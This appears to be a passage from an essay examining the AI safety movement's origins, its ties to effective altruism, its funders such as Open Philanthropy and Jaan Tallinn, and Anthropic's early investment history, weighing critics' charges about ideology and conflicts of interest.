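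Another problem with the eugenics argument is that a bad origin doesn't make an idea false. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to find bias in algorithms. We can use an idea's origins to decide where to look for mistakes, and an interest in ranking people by intelligence is a good place to look. But if leading figures in AI hold racist views, that is a reason to keep them away from decisions about other people's lives, and it isn't evidence about whether a very capable AI would resist being switched off.

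Bristow and colleagues use their distinction between a concept and a conception to argue that the ideas Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, which includes a view on AGI's place in history and on whether AGI is desirable. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety, which is keeping AI from doing serious harm, without holding that view. Bristow and colleagues add that a field can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable ways. They leave open how far corrupt ideologies influence the safety camp, and note that even the critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI researchers endorse the bundle.

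### Who belongs to the movement

The best description of the camp's social life comes from Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, who studied how its members form and spread their beliefs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself. It then describes four ways in which the ideas spread:

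- Online community-building, through careers advice and web forums.
- Forecasts about AI.
- Research papers.
- Prize competitions.

A student might read a forum post about the dangers of AI, ask a careers charity what to do about them, enter a competition and publish a paper. She would probably meet effective altruists at each step, and some would help her. She might become one herself, or accept the advice and prize money without joining them. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the research, says that members now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI.

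This is good evidence that effective altruism helped to organise the field. It can't show what share of people worried about extinction belong to the movement, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose to study one community closely and leave out parallel ones.

A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers reached well beyond that community, though it asked about risk, not membership. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or permanently and severely disempowers humanity, at 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, who cite the result, warn that answers to a similar earlier survey changed implausibly with slight changes in wording. The 5 per cent figure is therefore only a rough measure of concern outside the community.

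Bristow and colleagues report that critics also see the camp's members as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who therefore overlook dangers that other people can see. They think differences in background may partly explain why the safety camp and AI ethics have different priorities. In their view, the safety camp's research agenda mainly expresses utilitarian values, which favour the greatest total benefit, while AI ethics gives more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

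The camp's isolation makes this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities. They escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A reviewer from another field who finds the premise odd is more likely to notice a bad assumption than a friend from the same forum.

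Several of the most prominent people who warn of extinction came to the subject by routes other than effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades developing neural networks, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The worry is also older than the movement. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of human values came out in 2009, two years before effective altruists adopted their name. Some people must have joined the movement because they already feared AI, so membership can result from the fear as well as cause it.

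A belief in longtermism does not necessarily make people cautious either. In 2022 Elon Musk called a new book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The next year he founded xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's safety grading in 2026.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the field's largest charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The field would probably be much smaller if either the couple or Tallinn had lost interest ten years ago.

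Spending on AI safety was modest for a long time. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI, and Shulman and Thornley put more recent spending at under $100 million a year. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle. Very little of that can have gone to AI safety, because at $100 million a year it would take a century to spend $10 billion.

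The field's sources of money have since changed. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, when national institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere turned what had been a "one-donor field" into an international one. Investors expecting a return also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Critics who call the field a project of a few effective altruist donors are describing it as it was before ChatGPT.

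Funding also tracks research less closely than the critics assume. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that interpretability received only about $1 million in grants but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict, while funding for governance came before the publications. The interpretability figure must leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own staff, so it mainly shows that charitable grants don't explain why interpretability is the field's most popular subject.

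Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and effective altruism lost one of its richest sources of money within days. If the AI safety field had depended on such donors, it should have shrunk, but 2024 was a record year for founding new organisations. This is imperfect evidence of the field's independence, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, which brought in people and money from many other sources.

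Donors have had more influence in Washington than their spending on research suggests. In October 2023 Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was financing fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Bristow and colleagues cite the investigation for two complaints, one that the camp has been better than AI ethics at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and the other about conflicts of interest.

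The second complaint is more serious. Legislators often borrow staff paid by someone else, and a fellow who understands AI is useful to an office where nobody else does. But Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so his foundation was helping to staff the offices that might regulate a company he had a stake in. The public should know about such an arrangement even if every fellow behaved well. Still, it doesn't show that the fellows controlled policy. President Biden's order on AI, issued the same month, dealt with present harms as well as the most powerful models.

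### Anthropic

Effective altruist money changed the course of AI most by helping to start Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. Both rounds came before ChatGPT, when few ordinary investors would have paid so much for a laboratory without a product. The company also has close personal ties to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

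Anthropic plays down its ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. That may accurately describe how she sees herself, and a company can have employees and investors from a movement without sharing its beliefs, but her answer leaves out much of the company's history. The ties have weakened over time, because FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 and Amazon alone had by then committed $8 billion, more than ten times as much as Anthropic's first two funding rounds combined.

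This history fits Gebru and Torres's theory better than it fits the stereotype. In the stereotype, effective altruism leads people to warn about AI, but here some of the movement's richest supporters funded a company that builds AI. They presumably believed that the race would be safer with a careful laboratory at the front.

It is harder to show that money produces the warnings. A foundation that worries about extinction gives grants to people who already worry about it, so donors and recipients would agree even if no grant had changed anyone's mind. The order of events can sometimes help. Russell published a warning about superintelligence with Stephen Hawking in 2014, and Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to his new research centre at Berkeley two years later. The grant can't have caused the warning, although it surely helped him train students who agree with him.

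Recipients also act against their donors' interests. The Center for AI Safety accepted grants from Open Philanthropy and still published the statement that called Anthropic unsafe. This counts against the charge of a coordinated campaign. However, Anthropic's early investors and employees can now sell shares and give the proceeds to charity, as Torres fears, and some safety groups could come to depend on the company's value. Their donors would lose money if AI development slowed, as many of these groups want.
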